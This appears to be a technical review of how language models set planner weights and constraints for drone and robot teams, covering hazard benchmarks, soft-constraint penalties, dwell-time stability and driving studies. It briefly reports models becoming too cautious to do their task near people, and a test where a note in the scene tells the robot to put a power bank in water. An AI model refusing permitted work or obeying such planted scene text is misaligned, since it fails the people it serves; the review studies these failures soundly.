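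That range is hard to interpret. The top figure equals 10 out of 13, which suggests that it comes from the small physical set. Harm also includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand, and some tasks test resistance to malicious instructions rather than hazard recognition. Even so, the results show that models that score well on written questions do not reliably act safely. Some models also became too cautious to do the job when people were near the physical robot, although they had handled similar scenes in simulation. A benchmark that counted only harm would give these models a good score despite their failure to weigh risk against the task.

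An LLM's general knowledge may also cover household accidents better than a drone team's hazards. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, concludes that common sense is not enough for specialised physical work. For example, an LLM is unlikely to account for how a jammer's reach varies with the team's formation unless the prompt contains that rule.

### Distances, speeds and physical limits

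Ranking hazards also requires arithmetic. Suppose a fire burns 10 metres from a drone, and a truck 30 metres away approaches at 10 metres per second. The fire is nearer, but the truck arrives in three seconds. An LLM that knows a lot about fires and trucks will still rank them in the wrong order if it compares only their distances.

ASIMOV-2.0 tests related skills, with mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury with an average error of 0.75 seconds, and it came within half a second in 56% of the videos. In 0.75 seconds, Sinha and colleagues' simulated drone would fly almost 2 metres at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second. On a different test, which covers events such as a cup filling up, Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the moment of an event with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Because the tests differ, the larger error does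 not show a decline, but both errors are too large for avoiding a collision.

The models also struggled to respect a robot's physical limits. Jindal and colleagues gave them images and rules, such as a maximum weight the arm could lift, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often the rules about the gripper's shape and type. Fine-tuning a robotics model on only 200 more examples gave the lowest violation rate, so some of this weakness probably comes from a lack of suitable training data.

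For a robot team, a simpler remedy is to use a conventional program, which can compute each hazard's distance, closing speed and time to contact and write the results into the prompt. The LLM then has to judge only what those results mean for the mission, such as how the team is affected by a truck that is three seconds away.

### Adding a hazard that the planner lacks

FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, lets an LLM change the list of features, the measurable properties a robot uses to score a path, so the LLM isn't limited to the planner's existing terms. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes three steps that follow a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

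- Add: the LLM checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they do not, it names a new one, here the distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
- Generalise: the LLM infers the wider intention, which is to protect electronics, and rewrites the feature so that it also covers a phone.
- Mask: the LLM goes through the list and removes features that no longer matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

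The new list does not include weights for the features. FLEX learns those from demonstrations of the preferred movement, so the LLM recognises hazards but does not weigh them. It also does not have to notice the original hazard, because the person has already pointed it out.

The tests of FLEX used GPT-4o and scored paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). In seven small navigation problems on a grid, FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features fell to 0.59 when the correction called for generalising. Asking GPT-4o to make the whole edit in a single prompt gave erratic results, with averages between 0.64 and 0.99. In longer tests with a simulated arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball, FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and retained it as the objects changed.

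Twelve people then tried the system and rated FLEX significantly higher than both rival methods at understanding their intentions. Each participant saw the ideal path next to the robot's current one and typed a correction to bring the two closer. The study therefore shows that FLEX can interpret an ordinary remark, but it did not test whether people would spot the hazard without seeing the ideal path. Participants also watched a simulation rather than a physical arm, because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically.

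FLEX could in principle give a drone planner a term for fog or smoke. Infobae reports that the whole process takes about five seconds, as long as the interval between two weight updates in Wu and colleagues' flights. A more important limit than speed is that FLEX ignores information about degree, so a request to stay "even further" from the laptop doesn't raise the weight. Masking is a more important limit too, because wrongly removing a hazard feature lets the planner route the drone straight through the danger, which is worse than the detour caused by wrongly adding one.

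### Deciding how much a hazard counts

Weighing risk is the hardest of the three abilities to test, because there is no correct answer until someone states what the mission is worth. In *Guided Distillation and Risk Adaptive Evolution for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes a rule for weighing risk before the robots start, and no LLM runs during the mission. The system, GUIDER, steers 3 to 12 simulated robots around obstacles and one another.

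Each robot has a controller, trained by trial and error, that predicts a range of possible outcomes for every movement. A number α sets how pessimistically the robot judges them. With α = 0.1, it judges a movement by the average of the worst tenth of its outcomes, and with α = 1, by the average of them all. Suppose a shortcut earns 50 points nine times out of ten but ends in a collision, worth −100, the tenth time, while a detour always earns 30. The shortcut averages 35 over all outcomes, so a robot with α = 1 takes it. It averages only 20 over the worst half and −100 over the worst tenth, so a robot with α = 0.5 or 0.1 takes the detour.

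The LLM writes short programs that choose α from the current situation. A simulation scores each program by

*F* = (team success rate) − 2 · (collision rate) − 0.5 · (average time in seconds / 60).

The LLM then combines the logic of good programs or makes small changes to one, and the cycle repeats for ten generations of ten programs each. Automatic checks eliminated about 3.5% of the programs. The winning program runs in microseconds.

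The researchers tested the result on land and at sea, where vortices disturb the robots. Team success is the share of trials in which the whole team completed its task:

| Setting and method | Team success | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, GUIDER | 72.2% | 5.4% |
| Sea, ART-IQN | 58.3% | 9.2% |
| Land, GUIDER | 89.5% | 1.7% |
| Land, ART-IQN | 76.5% | 3.3% |
| Land, Ada-IQN | 62.4% | 0.7% |

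ART-IQN and Ada-IQN also adapt their caution, ART-IQN based on the controller's own uncertainty and Ada-IQN by a hand-written rule. The figures average 100 trials per condition over five training runs, so they are much more reliable than the single counts from the drone system. Part of GUIDER's advantage comes from a small model, trained on an LLM's advice, that guides the controller when it is uncertain. But GUIDER achieved higher team success than versions that kept this guidance and used a rival's risk rule, so the evolved programs contributed too. None of the rivals used the same evolutionary search without an LLM, so the LLM's own contribution is unclear.

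The two winning programs differ sensibly. The land program uses simple distances and looks one step ahead. The sea program computes the time to collision, looks several steps ahead and sets α to zero when it predicts a crash, so that only the worst outcome counts. An LLM that writes such a formula once does not have to repeat the arithmetic in every prompt.

However, the researchers, not the LLM, decided how bad a collision is by making the collision rate count twice as much as the success rate. By their score, GUIDER clearly beats Ada-IQN on land, but Ada-IQN would win through its caution if collisions counted about 30 times as much as success. An LLM can find a rule that serves a stated priority, but these results do not show that it can choose the priority. The finished program also stays fixed during the mission, so it cannot respond to a kind of hazard that its inputs leave out.

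### What the text leaves out

An LLM that reads only text can rank only the hazards described in its prompt. If the status report lists two minor hazards and omits a serious one, the LLM can put the two in a reasonable order and explain the ranking well, but the planner weights will still be wrong.

Errors in the description can do more damage than omissions. In the driving simulator, the object detector sometimes labelled ordinary stop signs as "images of stop signs". A driver should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, so an LLM that receives this label could reason correctly and still have the car run a real stop sign. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by giving the text-based detectors correct descriptions, so those scores are closer to an upper limit than to what the detectors would achieve with a real camera.

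Giving the model the images directly removes one translation step. In the same simulator, GPT-4 with vision caught 89% of anomalies with 10% false alarms when it wrote out its reasoning. However, the drop from text to video in ASIMOV-2.0 shows that visual input brings errors of its own. Images can also introduce false information. In one RoboRisk task, a written note in the scene contains an instruction to put a power bank in water, and the model has to treat the note as part of the scene rather than as an order. Cameras cannot detect some hazards, such as a jammer's signal. The drones can detect the signal only through a radio measurement, a lost connection or a warning from a person, and the LLM depends on that report being right.

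## What happens to safety when the weights change while robots are moving?

An LLM affects the robots only through the numbers it passes to the planner, even when it has identified the hazards correctly. The effects of those numbers depend on how engineers wrote the optimisation problem, and are mostly the same whether an LLM, a formula or a person supplies them. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes a family of controllers that control engineers already study, in which the weights change during operation while the robot model and constraints stay fixed.

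To be safe, the robots must stay out of places where they can come to harm, which the constraints are meant to ensure. Their motion must also be stable, meaning that it settles after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. Changing the weights can damage either of these without affecting the other.

### What a weight can buy

A drone might be following a vehicle along a straight line, with the vehicle at 10 metres and a danger zone that begins at 6 metres. If the edge of the zone is a hard constraint, the planner chooses the drone's position *x* by minimising *w*₁(*x* − 10)² subject to *x* ≤ 6. It chooses *x* = 6 for every positive *w*₁. The weights only affect how the planner ranks positions that satisfy the constraint, so no choice of weights can make it pick a position beyond the edge.

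This protection holds only while the problem is feasible, meaning that at least one position satisfies all the constraints. A drone already inside the zone may have no such position within reach, so engineers make the zone's boundary a soft constraint. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists disturbances, estimation errors and mismatches between the model and the real system as causes of this infeasibility.

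With a soft edge, the planner minimises

*w*₁(*x* − 10)² + *w*₃ν, subject to *x* ≤ 6 + ν and ν ≥ 0.

Beyond the edge, the slack ν equals *x* − 6, and the total is lowest at *x* = 10 − *w*₃/(2*w*₁). If that formula gives less than 6, the drone stops at 6.

| Tracking weight *w*₁ | Zone weight *w*₃ | Drone's position | Distance inside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 4 | 8 m | 2 m |
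| 1 | 10 | 6 m | 0 m |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 m | 3.5 m |

As expected, halving the zone weight from 8 to 4 lets the drone 2 metres into the zone. The last two rows are more troubling because the zone weight is 10 in both. If an LLM responds to a request for closer tracking by raising *w*₁ without changing the zone weight, the drone goes 3.5 metres into the zone.

If the bounds were 1 and 10, both settings would pass Wu and colleagues' range check, because it limits each weight separately and doesn't check their ratio.

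### The price at which a soft constraint holds

In the example, the soft edge keeps the drone out of the zone whenever *w*₃ is at least 8 times *w*₁. At the edge, the drone is 4 metres from the vehicle, and moving closer reduces the tracking term at a rate of 2 · 4 · *w*₁ = 8*w*₁ per metre. If the zone's penalty rises by at least that much per metre, entering the zone never lowers the planner's total. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the hard constraint, which is the rate at which the planner's total would fall if the edge moved back slightly.

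A penalty above this threshold is called exact. The soft problem then has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one is solvable, and it still returns a command when the hard one is not. MPC researchers still cite Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, for this result.

A squared penalty has no such threshold. If the planner minimises *w*₁(*x* − 10)² + *w*₃ν², the drone goes to

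*x* = 6 + 4*w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₃).

With *w*₁ = 1, the robot stops at 6.44 metres for *w*₃ = 8, at 6.04 for *w*₃ = 100 and at 6.004 for *w*₃ = 1,000. It never stops at exactly 6, because the first centimetre inside the zone adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, while the gain in tracking at the edge is still 8 per metre. Some designs add squared and unsquared penalties together. In *BP-MPC* (2023), the combined penalty is exact only if the weight on the unsquared part is large enough.

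Wu and colleagues' planner penalises the unsquared size of the slack, so a threshold can exist for it, but that threshold changes as the robots move. Suppose the weights are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₃ = 10, which held the drone at 6 metres, and the vehicle drives on to 16 metres. The threshold rises from 8 to 20, and the drone follows to 11 metres, 5 metres inside the zone, although no weight has changed. To keep the drone out of the zone, an engineer must therefore know the worst case. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) states that the penalty must exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states. That number is generally unknown in advance, so designers tune the penalty.

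Making *w*₃ very large can cause numerical and stability problems. When the hard problem has no solution, the size of the penalty affects the numerical conditioning of the soft one and so the solver's performance, according to *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024). For a drone, this happens when it is already inside the zone and most needs a good command. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) reports that a large penalty can also weaken the stability properties of existing soft-constrained designs, and proposes a design that avoids this.

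A better remedy is to deny the LLM control of the ratio between the tracking weights and the slack penalty. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) does this for a neural network that sets the weights of an MPC, by making the tracking weights always add up to one and fixing the slack penalty. If *w*₁ can never exceed 1 in the example, and the vehicle never goes more than 4 metres past the edge, a fixed *w*₃ of 8 always keeps the drone out. The network can still make some steps of the plan count more than others through another weight, which scales tracking and slack together and so doesn't change the ratio between them. According to the paper, the fixed penalty stays above the multipliers "in practice", which is weaker than a proof. Even so, the same normalisation would take little effort to add to a system where an LLM sets the weights.

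### Stable settings that fail in alternation

Changing weights can also cause harm when every setting is good on its own. Suppose two drones react to each other's tracking errors, and the LLM switches the planner between two settings. Under setting A, each drone keeps half of its own error from one step to the next, and drone 1 also picks up twice the error of drone 2. Under setting B, the roles are reversed. In matrix form, the errors of the two drones are multiplied at each step by

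A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] or B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Either setting is stable if it is left unchanged. Under A, drone 2's error halves at every step, and once it has faded, drone 1's error fades too. These matrices are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but a planner for a linear system with quadratic costs does produce a different matrix of this kind for each ratio of weights.

Now let the settings alternate at every step, starting with no error for drone 1 and an error of 1 for drone 2:

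| Step | Setting | Error of drone 1 | Error of drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 4.25 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 2.13 |
| 4 | B | 4.5 | 19.06 |

Each switch happens just as one drone has picked up a large error, and the new setting passes double that error to the other drone. One step under A followed by one under B multiplies the errors by the matrix [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]], whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.49. Every pair of steps can therefore multiply the size of the errors by up to about 4.49.

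If each setting is held for ten steps, at most about 0.15% of the errors remains after twenty steps. Five steps is the shortest hold that makes the errors shrink, since with four they can still grow by up to 0.8% per pair of holds.

The shortest time for which every setting must stay in force is the dwell time. A looser version, the average dwell time, allows a burst of quick changes if slow ones make up for it. *Hybrid Control of ADT Switched Linear Systems subject to Actuator Saturation* (2026) states the standard condition for the average,

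τ ≥ ln(μ)/λ₀.

The condition relies on a Lyapunov function, a number that, like energy, falls as the system settles. λ₀ is the rate at which it falls while the setting is unchanged, and μ is the largest factor by which it can jump at a switch. If a single Lyapunov function falls under all the settings, there is no jump and no limit on how often the LLM may switch.

For a planner with changing weights, the total cost can serve as the energy. Suppose all weights lie between 1 and 10, so that a change of weights can raise the total at most tenfold, and suppose the total falls by 10% per step while the weights stay fixed. Weight changes must then be at least ln(10)/0.105, or about 22, steps apart on average. Under these assumptions, the real drones' interval of about 50 steps would be long enough, but the simulated interval of two to three steps would not. The condition is sufficient but not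 necessary, so failing it does not prove instability. Wu and colleagues also do not show that their planner's cost falls at a steady rate, which would be hard to show for a planner that looks one step ahead while its targets keep moving.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies a closely related case, in which a linear system switches between controllers that would each stabilise it alone. It derives a minimum wait between switches, which is shorter when the outgoing controller settles the system quickly. An engineer could use such a result to set a simple timer that blocks new weights until the wait is over.

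A timer would protect stability but would not keep a drone out of the zone. With *w*₁ = *w*₃ = 10, the drone on the line settles stably at 9.5 metres, which is 3.5 metres inside the zone, and stays there for as long as those weights are in place.

### Which parts of the MPC proofs survive

Textbook guarantees for MPC come from two separate proofs, and a change of weights affects them differently.

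*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) proves continued feasibility, which means that if the planner has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof uses the usual argument that the planner can form a permitted plan, though perhaps not the best one, by taking the rest of its old plan and adding one movement from a backup controller known to be safe at the end of the plan. This argument does not depend on the cost, so an LLM can change the weights at any moment without invalidating it, as long as the constraints, the robot model and the backup controller's safe region stay the same.

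A planner that looks only one step ahead, like the one in the drone system, has no old plan to reuse. For example, a drone might be 4 metres from a wall, flying 2 metres per step and able to change that distance by at most 1 metre from one step to the next. A high weight on energy keeps the speed at 2 metres per step, which leaves enough room to brake. A high weight on tracking a vehicle near the wall may raise the speed to 3. The drone then ends the step 1 metre from the wall, which satisfies the hard constraint, but it must fly at least 2 metres in the next step and will hit the wall. The choice of weights has made the next problem infeasible, even though the drone met every constraint in the current one.

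With soft constraints, the planner always has a command to send, because the solver can always find a solution if the slack is large enough. But finding a solution no longer guarantees that the drone stays out of the zone.

The other proof shows stability, and it does assume a fixed cost. It treats the planner's best total as the energy and shows that

*V*(next state) ≤ *V*(current state) − (cost of the step just taken).

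The proof requires the plan's total cost to keep falling until the robot reaches its goal, and two totals can be compared only if the same weights produced them. If the total falls from 20 to 15 under the old weights but the new weights turn that 15 into 60, the total has risen and the proof no longer holds. Many designs also use the weights to compute a terminal cost, which stands for everything beyond the end of the plan. When the weights change, the software has to recompute this terminal cost. Otherwise the proof fails even if the new weights then stay fixed.

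Designs without terminal conditions depend even more on the cost. The stability proof in *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models* (2026) requires detectability, which means that the state's distance from its goal must show up in the cost. An LLM that set the tracking weight to zero could remove that property, because the planner's total cost would then barely increase when a drone lost its target.

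### Settings that arrive late

An LLM's answer is based on a situation that has already passed. In the drone flights, the data behind new weights were almost a second old when the weights arrived, and about 5.9 seconds old when the next weights replaced them about 50 optimiser steps later. The data behind a task assignment were more than 21 seconds old by the time the next assignment replaced it.

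The delay can make a sensible rule produce bad behaviour. Suppose the LLM sets *w*₁ = 10 when the report shows poor tracking and *w*₁ = 1 when it shows the drone inside the danger zone, with *w*₃ = 10 throughout. The drone flies to 9.5 metres, the next report shows it inside the zone, and the LLM sends it back to 6 metres. The following report shows poor tracking, so the LLM sends it in again. Each setting lasts far longer than the dwell time in the two-drone example, but the drone still spends roughly every other five-second period inside the danger zone.

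A long dwell time lets the robots' motion settle before the next weight change, but it also keeps a wrong setting in force for longer and lets the data behind that setting grow older. One option is to let the robots return to approved cautious weights at any time and apply the dwell time only to switches to bolder ones. A stability proof would still have to cover the switches back to cautious weights.

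Du and Chan propose using tools from networked control, the study of control over slow and unreliable connections. They treat the LLM's response time as a transmission delay and a failed call as a lost data packet. Methods exist for bounding the effects of both, but they require a formula for how the delayed signal depends on the robots' state, and nobody has one for an LLM that reads a status report. Du and Chan note that stability across mode changes triggered by an LLM remains "largely unanalyzed".

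### If the model's error were bounded

Du and Chan also give a more general reason to believe that an LLM can supervise a controller safely. They write the LLM's setting as

θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error, and they make three assumptions:

- Large errors are rare. The probability that ‖δ‖ exceeds a size ε is at most β(ε), a number that depends on ε.
- The controller responds in proportion. An error in the settings changes the command by at most *L*‖δ‖, for some fixed number *L*.
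- With ideal settings, the loop is input-to-state stable, which means that a limited disturbance can push the state only a limited distance from its goal.

Under these assumptions, a wrong setting affects the robots much as a gust of wind would. They may stray, but only within a band that widens with the size of the model's errors and the time between its answers. The logic is sound, and engineers can see from it what they would have to establish. Du and Chan offer it as a template rather than a theorem, and each assumption is problematic for a robot team.

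In their survey, Du and Chan doubt the assumption that errors are rare more than any other. They concede that nobody can yet reliably bound an LLM's error, and they call finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field. The model sounds confident even when it is wrong, so its output probabilities do not reveal its error rate. Even a bound on each answer would not rule out frequent errors. The action LLM answers every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, so if 1% of its answers exceed the tolerated error, the drones fly with about seven bad settings per hour.

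If the range check accepts only weights between 1 and 10, no accepted weight can be wrong by more than 9. This bounded disturbance leads to a bounded deviation, but the bound is too loose to keep the drone safe. In the example on the line, changing *w*₁ from 1 to 10 moves the drone 3.5 metres into the danger zone, where it can lose its camera while still well within the bound.

Small changes can also have large effects in common situations. If two routes around an obstacle are almost equally good, a tiny change in the weights can make the solver switch from one to the other. An error in a task assignment can't be small, because each entry in the table is either 0 or 1.

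Even the ideal setting θ* is hard to determine, because for weights it depends on how much risk the mission justifies. An LLM that always chose the ideal setting could still cause instability. If settings A and B were each ideal when the LLM chose them, δ would be zero at every step, but the two drones' errors would still grow 4.49-fold with every pair of steps. The template excludes this only by assuming that the loop with ideal settings is stable as those settings change, which a dwell-time argument would have to prove.

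### Schemes that come with a proof

Some researchers have proved guarantees for narrower arrangements in which language affects a controller. *InstructMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) keeps the controller's weights fixed and uses an LLM to forecast disturbances. (A different Wu developed the drone system.) The LLM reads a description of the context, such as the wind, and assigns a probability to each of several stored scenarios. The forecast is the average of the scenarios' disturbances, weighted by these probabilities, and an ordinary MPC plans with it. Once the real disturbances are known, the system adjusts the LLM to improve its forecasts.

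The guarantee limits regret, the forecaster's total extra cost compared with the best fixed version of the same forecaster, chosen with hindsight. Over *T* steps, regret grows no faster than √(*T* log *T*). Leaving out constants, that is about 21 after 100 steps and 303 after 10,000, so the average extra cost per step falls about sevenfold. The forecaster therefore ends up performing about as well as its best fixed version, which may itself be poor.

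The regret theorem proves neither safety nor stability. Regret adds up costs over the whole run, so a good average can hide a dangerous moment. The theorem covers linear systems with bounded disturbances and no limits on the state, so it doesn't account for areas the robot must avoid. It also assumes that the forecast is linear in the model's adjustable parameters, which is at best an approximation for an LLM. In a simulated test, a robot followed a curved path through random gusts, and its average path over 20 runs was closer to the target with the adjusted LLM than with no forecast. In that test, Wu, Ai and Li adjusted the LLM in batches, after collecting 240 comparisons between scenarios, whereas the theorem assumes an update at every step.

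Yi and Lestas (2026), in *LiFT-MPC*, do prove a form of stability. Their controller charges and discharges a large battery, and news text corrects its forecast of electricity prices. The price is part of the planner's cost, so language really does change the objective here, but only through a term proportional to the command. The weights on the battery's state and on the size of the command stay fixed. The command therefore has the form

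*u* = −*Kx* + *v*,

where language affects *v* but never *K*, the part that reacts to the state. Without changes in *K*, there is no switching between matrices and no need for a dwell time. If *v* never differs by more than δ̄ from its value under perfect forecasts, the distance between the actual and the ideal state is at most

*c*ρᵗ · (initial distance) + *c*‖*B*‖δ̄/(1 − ρ).

*B* describes how strongly commands move the state, and *c* and ρ describe how quickly the controller removes an error. Since ρ is less than 1, the first part shrinks toward zero, leaving a band proportional to δ̄. This result turns Du and Chan's template into a theorem for one kind of system, but it still assumes the bound on the error.

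The paper's battery example shows how wide such a band can be. Its parameters give ρ ≈ 0.85, so each megawatt of mismatch in *v* allows the charge to stray by about 3.4 megawatt-hours. If prices enter the formula in dollars per megawatt-hour, as the paper's profit calculation implies, an error of one dollar in the current price alone shifts *v* by about 850 megawatts. The band then extends about 2,900 megawatt-hours on either side, while the battery holds only 200. In the experiments, the controller cut off every command at the battery's physical limits, and Yi and Lestas leave the effect on their bounds to future work. Online correction still raised trading rewards over two years from about 0.56 to 2.59 million Australian dollars, though a perfect forecast would have earned more than 20 times as much.

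In both schemes, the language model supplies only forecasts, and the weights that determine how the controller reacts never change. The proofs depend on these restrictions, so neither carries over to the drone system. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) allows more change but involves no LLM. It lets a neural controller change during operation and proves, under conditions on the changes, that bounded disturbances still lead to bounded states and commands. For a drone near a danger zone, such a proof would rule out swings that grow without limit, but the drone would still need a hard constraint or a sufficiently high penalty on slack to stay outside.

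## How well do language models set planner parameters in tests?

When a person says how they want a robot to behave, language models usually adjust the planner's weights in the right direction. The robot's movement does not always change as requested, and few tests measure whether that movement is safe. Almost all the evidence comes from single vehicles: a model racing car, a simulated car in traffic, a wheelchair and a small wheeled robot. Their planners score possible movements by a weighted sum of goals, as the planner in Wu and colleagues' drone system does, so the tests are fair evidence of how well a language model turns words into settings. They are weaker evidence about teams, where a new setting affects several robots that react to one another.

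### Ratings in place of raw weights

*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that let people give spoken-style instructions to a wheeled robot moving among pedestrians. LLMs handle raw weights badly, so the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the importance of each goal from 0 to 10. A program then divided each rating by the average rating to get the weight. The model directly set quantities with a physical meaning, such as the target speed. It could also write code for a new goal, such as following a person.

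The researchers tried six requests about weights ten times each, and 58 of the 60 answers changed the weights as intended. Both failures came from the request "Be smoother." The model raised the ratings for smooth movement, but it raised those for path-following more. Suppose five ratings all start at 5, so that every weight is 1. If the model raises the two smoothness ratings to 6 and the two path ratings to 9, the average rating becomes 7 and the smoothness weights fall to 6/7, or about 0.86, so the planner gives smoothness less priority than before the request.

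The model also wrote correct code for new goals in 58 of 60 attempts. In one of the two errors, it was told to maximise the distance to the nearest person but wrote a term that minimised it.

Researchers tested the default behaviour and five added instructions ten times each in a simulated corridor with pedestrians. Avoiding people was a hard constraint, and the LLM could change only the goals. None of the 60 runs ended in a collision, but that many runs cannot rule out a collision rate of up to about 5%.

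The instruction "Drive carefully" cut the robot's average speed from 2.49 to 1.38 metres per second, but the robot also came closer to people. Its closest approach averaged 0.15 metres, compared with 0.22 metres by default and 0.19 metres under "Drive quickly." A drone supervisor who asks for care near a danger zone could likewise get a drone that slows down without keeping its distance, and so spends longer in the zone. Naming a distance worked better. When the instruction was to try to stay at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians, the closest approach averaged 1.16 metres.

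Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same idea to a simulated car merging into traffic. Their planner tries out many random sequences of steering and acceleration, predicts where each would lead, and blends them so that the cheapest count most. GPT-4o-mini sets a target speed and six whole-number ratings. (The prompt asks for 0 to 10, while the paper's text gives the range as 1 to 10.) A program converts each rating λ into a weight by

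weight = (expert's nominal weight) · λ / (average of all six ratings).

The LLM also describes the change in plain words, and the planner uses the new weights only after the passenger, who doesn't see the numbers, approves that description. The LLM cannot change one setting, a very high penalty on any path whose estimated probability of collision exceeds a threshold.

The ratings changed sensibly. For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model rated speed at 5 and gentle acceleration at 7. For "We are very late, please be quick", it rated speed at 9 and gentle acceleration at 2. The ride changed much less. The target speed ranged from 10 to 20 metres per second, but the car's average speed stayed between 3.14 and 3.54 because the surrounding traffic limited it.

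Some comfort measures moved in the wrong direction. The dizzy passenger's car accelerated and braked at 0.25 metres per second squared on average. After the passenger reported feeling better and asked for normal driving, the figure fell to 0.22. The steering also changed more quickly while the passenger was dizzy. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that comfort requests lowered both measures, but their table shows the opposite in this case. They report no repeat runs, so the difference may be due to chance, as may the improvements.

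### A crash caused by a sentence

In one simulation in the 2026 driving study, the car had to join a road from a ramp while another driver refused to give way. The LLM received a description of the situation instead of a passenger's wish. One description put safety before progress, and the model weighted collision risk at 8 and speed at 3. The other stated that the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate collision risk, and the model weighted collision risk at 5 and speed at 7. The car crashed when the researchers used the second set of weights before it had merged.

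The dangerous settings were ordinary. The six ratings averaged 5, so the conversion formula gave a collision weight of exactly 100, the value the experts had chosen for safe driving. But the model had also raised the speed weight by 40% and cut the penalty on acceleration by 40%, so collision risk counted for less by comparison. The fixed high penalty did not prevent the crash because it was only a soft constraint.

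The LLM gave a reasonable answer to a description that was false at that moment. Matching each description to the right phase of the manoeuvre avoided the crash. The researchers' design requires a person or a scene-recognition program to do that matching, and they did not test how often such a program would be wrong.

### When the model can move the limits too

Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, gave an LLM more control over a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car's MPC has eleven adjustable settings. Five are weights, and the other six set limits on speed, acceleration and sideways force, and the car's margin from the edge of the track.

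Two language modules work in sequence. DecisionxLLM reads about two seconds of positions, speeds and distances to the walls, and decides whether the car is doing what the person asked. If it isn't, the module writes a short correction, such as an instruction to speed up and move towards the centre. MPCxLLM turns that correction into new settings. Both can run on the car's computer, using small models fine-tuned on examples from GPT-4o.

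Baumann and colleagues write that the MPC ensures safety by satisfying its constraints, but the LLM can change those constraints and is allowed to set the track margin as low as zero. In one example, the model was told only to reverse the car and returned a margin of 0.1, below the published default of 0.45. The solver would enforce the smaller margin as strictly as the larger one, and the feasibility proof described earlier covers only fixed constraints.

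The team tested the parameter module in simulation with four instructions: stay as far from the walls as possible, hold 1.25 metres per second, reverse at 1 metre per second, and drive less jerkily. For each one, they measured how far the car deviated from the instruction and by what percentage the LLM's settings reduced this error compared with the default controller. The default controller follows the racing line and receives no instruction.

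The best small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reduced the error by 52.2% on average. After it was compressed to run fast enough on the car, the average reduction was 46.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's 46.3%. The results varied widely between instructions. The compressed model cut the speed error by 86% and the reversing error by 71%, but made the ride 3% less smooth than the default.

The large gains on the reversing test are less impressive than they look, because a default controller that drives forwards is bound to fail it. To reverse at a given speed, the LLM only has to copy a number from the request into the minimum and maximum speed, which an ordinary speed control could also do. A smoother ride requires trading off several weights, and the compressed model brought no gain there.

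Baumann and colleagues do not say how many runs each figure is based on, and they warn that the simulation varies from run to run. They measured driving error but did not report a collision rate. They also demonstrated the system on a physical car, but gave no statistics for those tests. In one test, the car had hit a wall and the LLM correctly chose to back out, although its reasoning included the false claim that the car's sideways speed was high, when the readings were below 0.1 metres per second. Each answer from the compressed model took about 5.5 seconds on the car's computer.

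### Learning from laps instead of examples

A model that learns from another model's answers never finds out how the car drove. Boyle, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *RobotxR1*, added that feedback. During training, the LLM proposes settings, the simulated car drives a lap with them, and the model receives the reward

(default error − error with the LLM's settings) / (default error),

which cannot fall below −4. If the default error is 2 metres per second and the LLM's settings reduce it to 0.5, the reward is 0.75. If they increase it to 6, the reward is −2. Two further rewards encourage answers in the right format with valid parameter names. The model gradually comes to favour the kinds of answer that earn more.

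Boyle and colleagues trained the models on a circular track and tested them on a more complicated one, with five rewordings of each instruction. Training on laps helped small models considerably. It raised the average improvement from 50.4% to 63.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, which had already learned from examples, and from 11.3% to 41.5% for the 1.5B version. The paper reports the second gain as 20.2 percentage points, but the difference between its figures is 30.2.

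The paper's headline result is that the 3B model beat GPT-4o, which is far larger. The separate scores are less clear:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-3B after training on laps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the centre | 5.0% | 39.9% |
| Hold a set speed | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| Reverse | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Drive smoothly | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Average improvement | 58.5% | 63.3% |

The small model had the better average only because of its results on the instruction to keep to the centre, and GPT-4o did better on the other three instructions. Each average covers 20 runs, five per instruction. The small model had also been trained on the error measure used in the test, while GPT-4o had only its prompt. Still, the result shows that a model small enough to run on the vehicle can perform about as well as a large cloud model, at least on a narrow set of requests.

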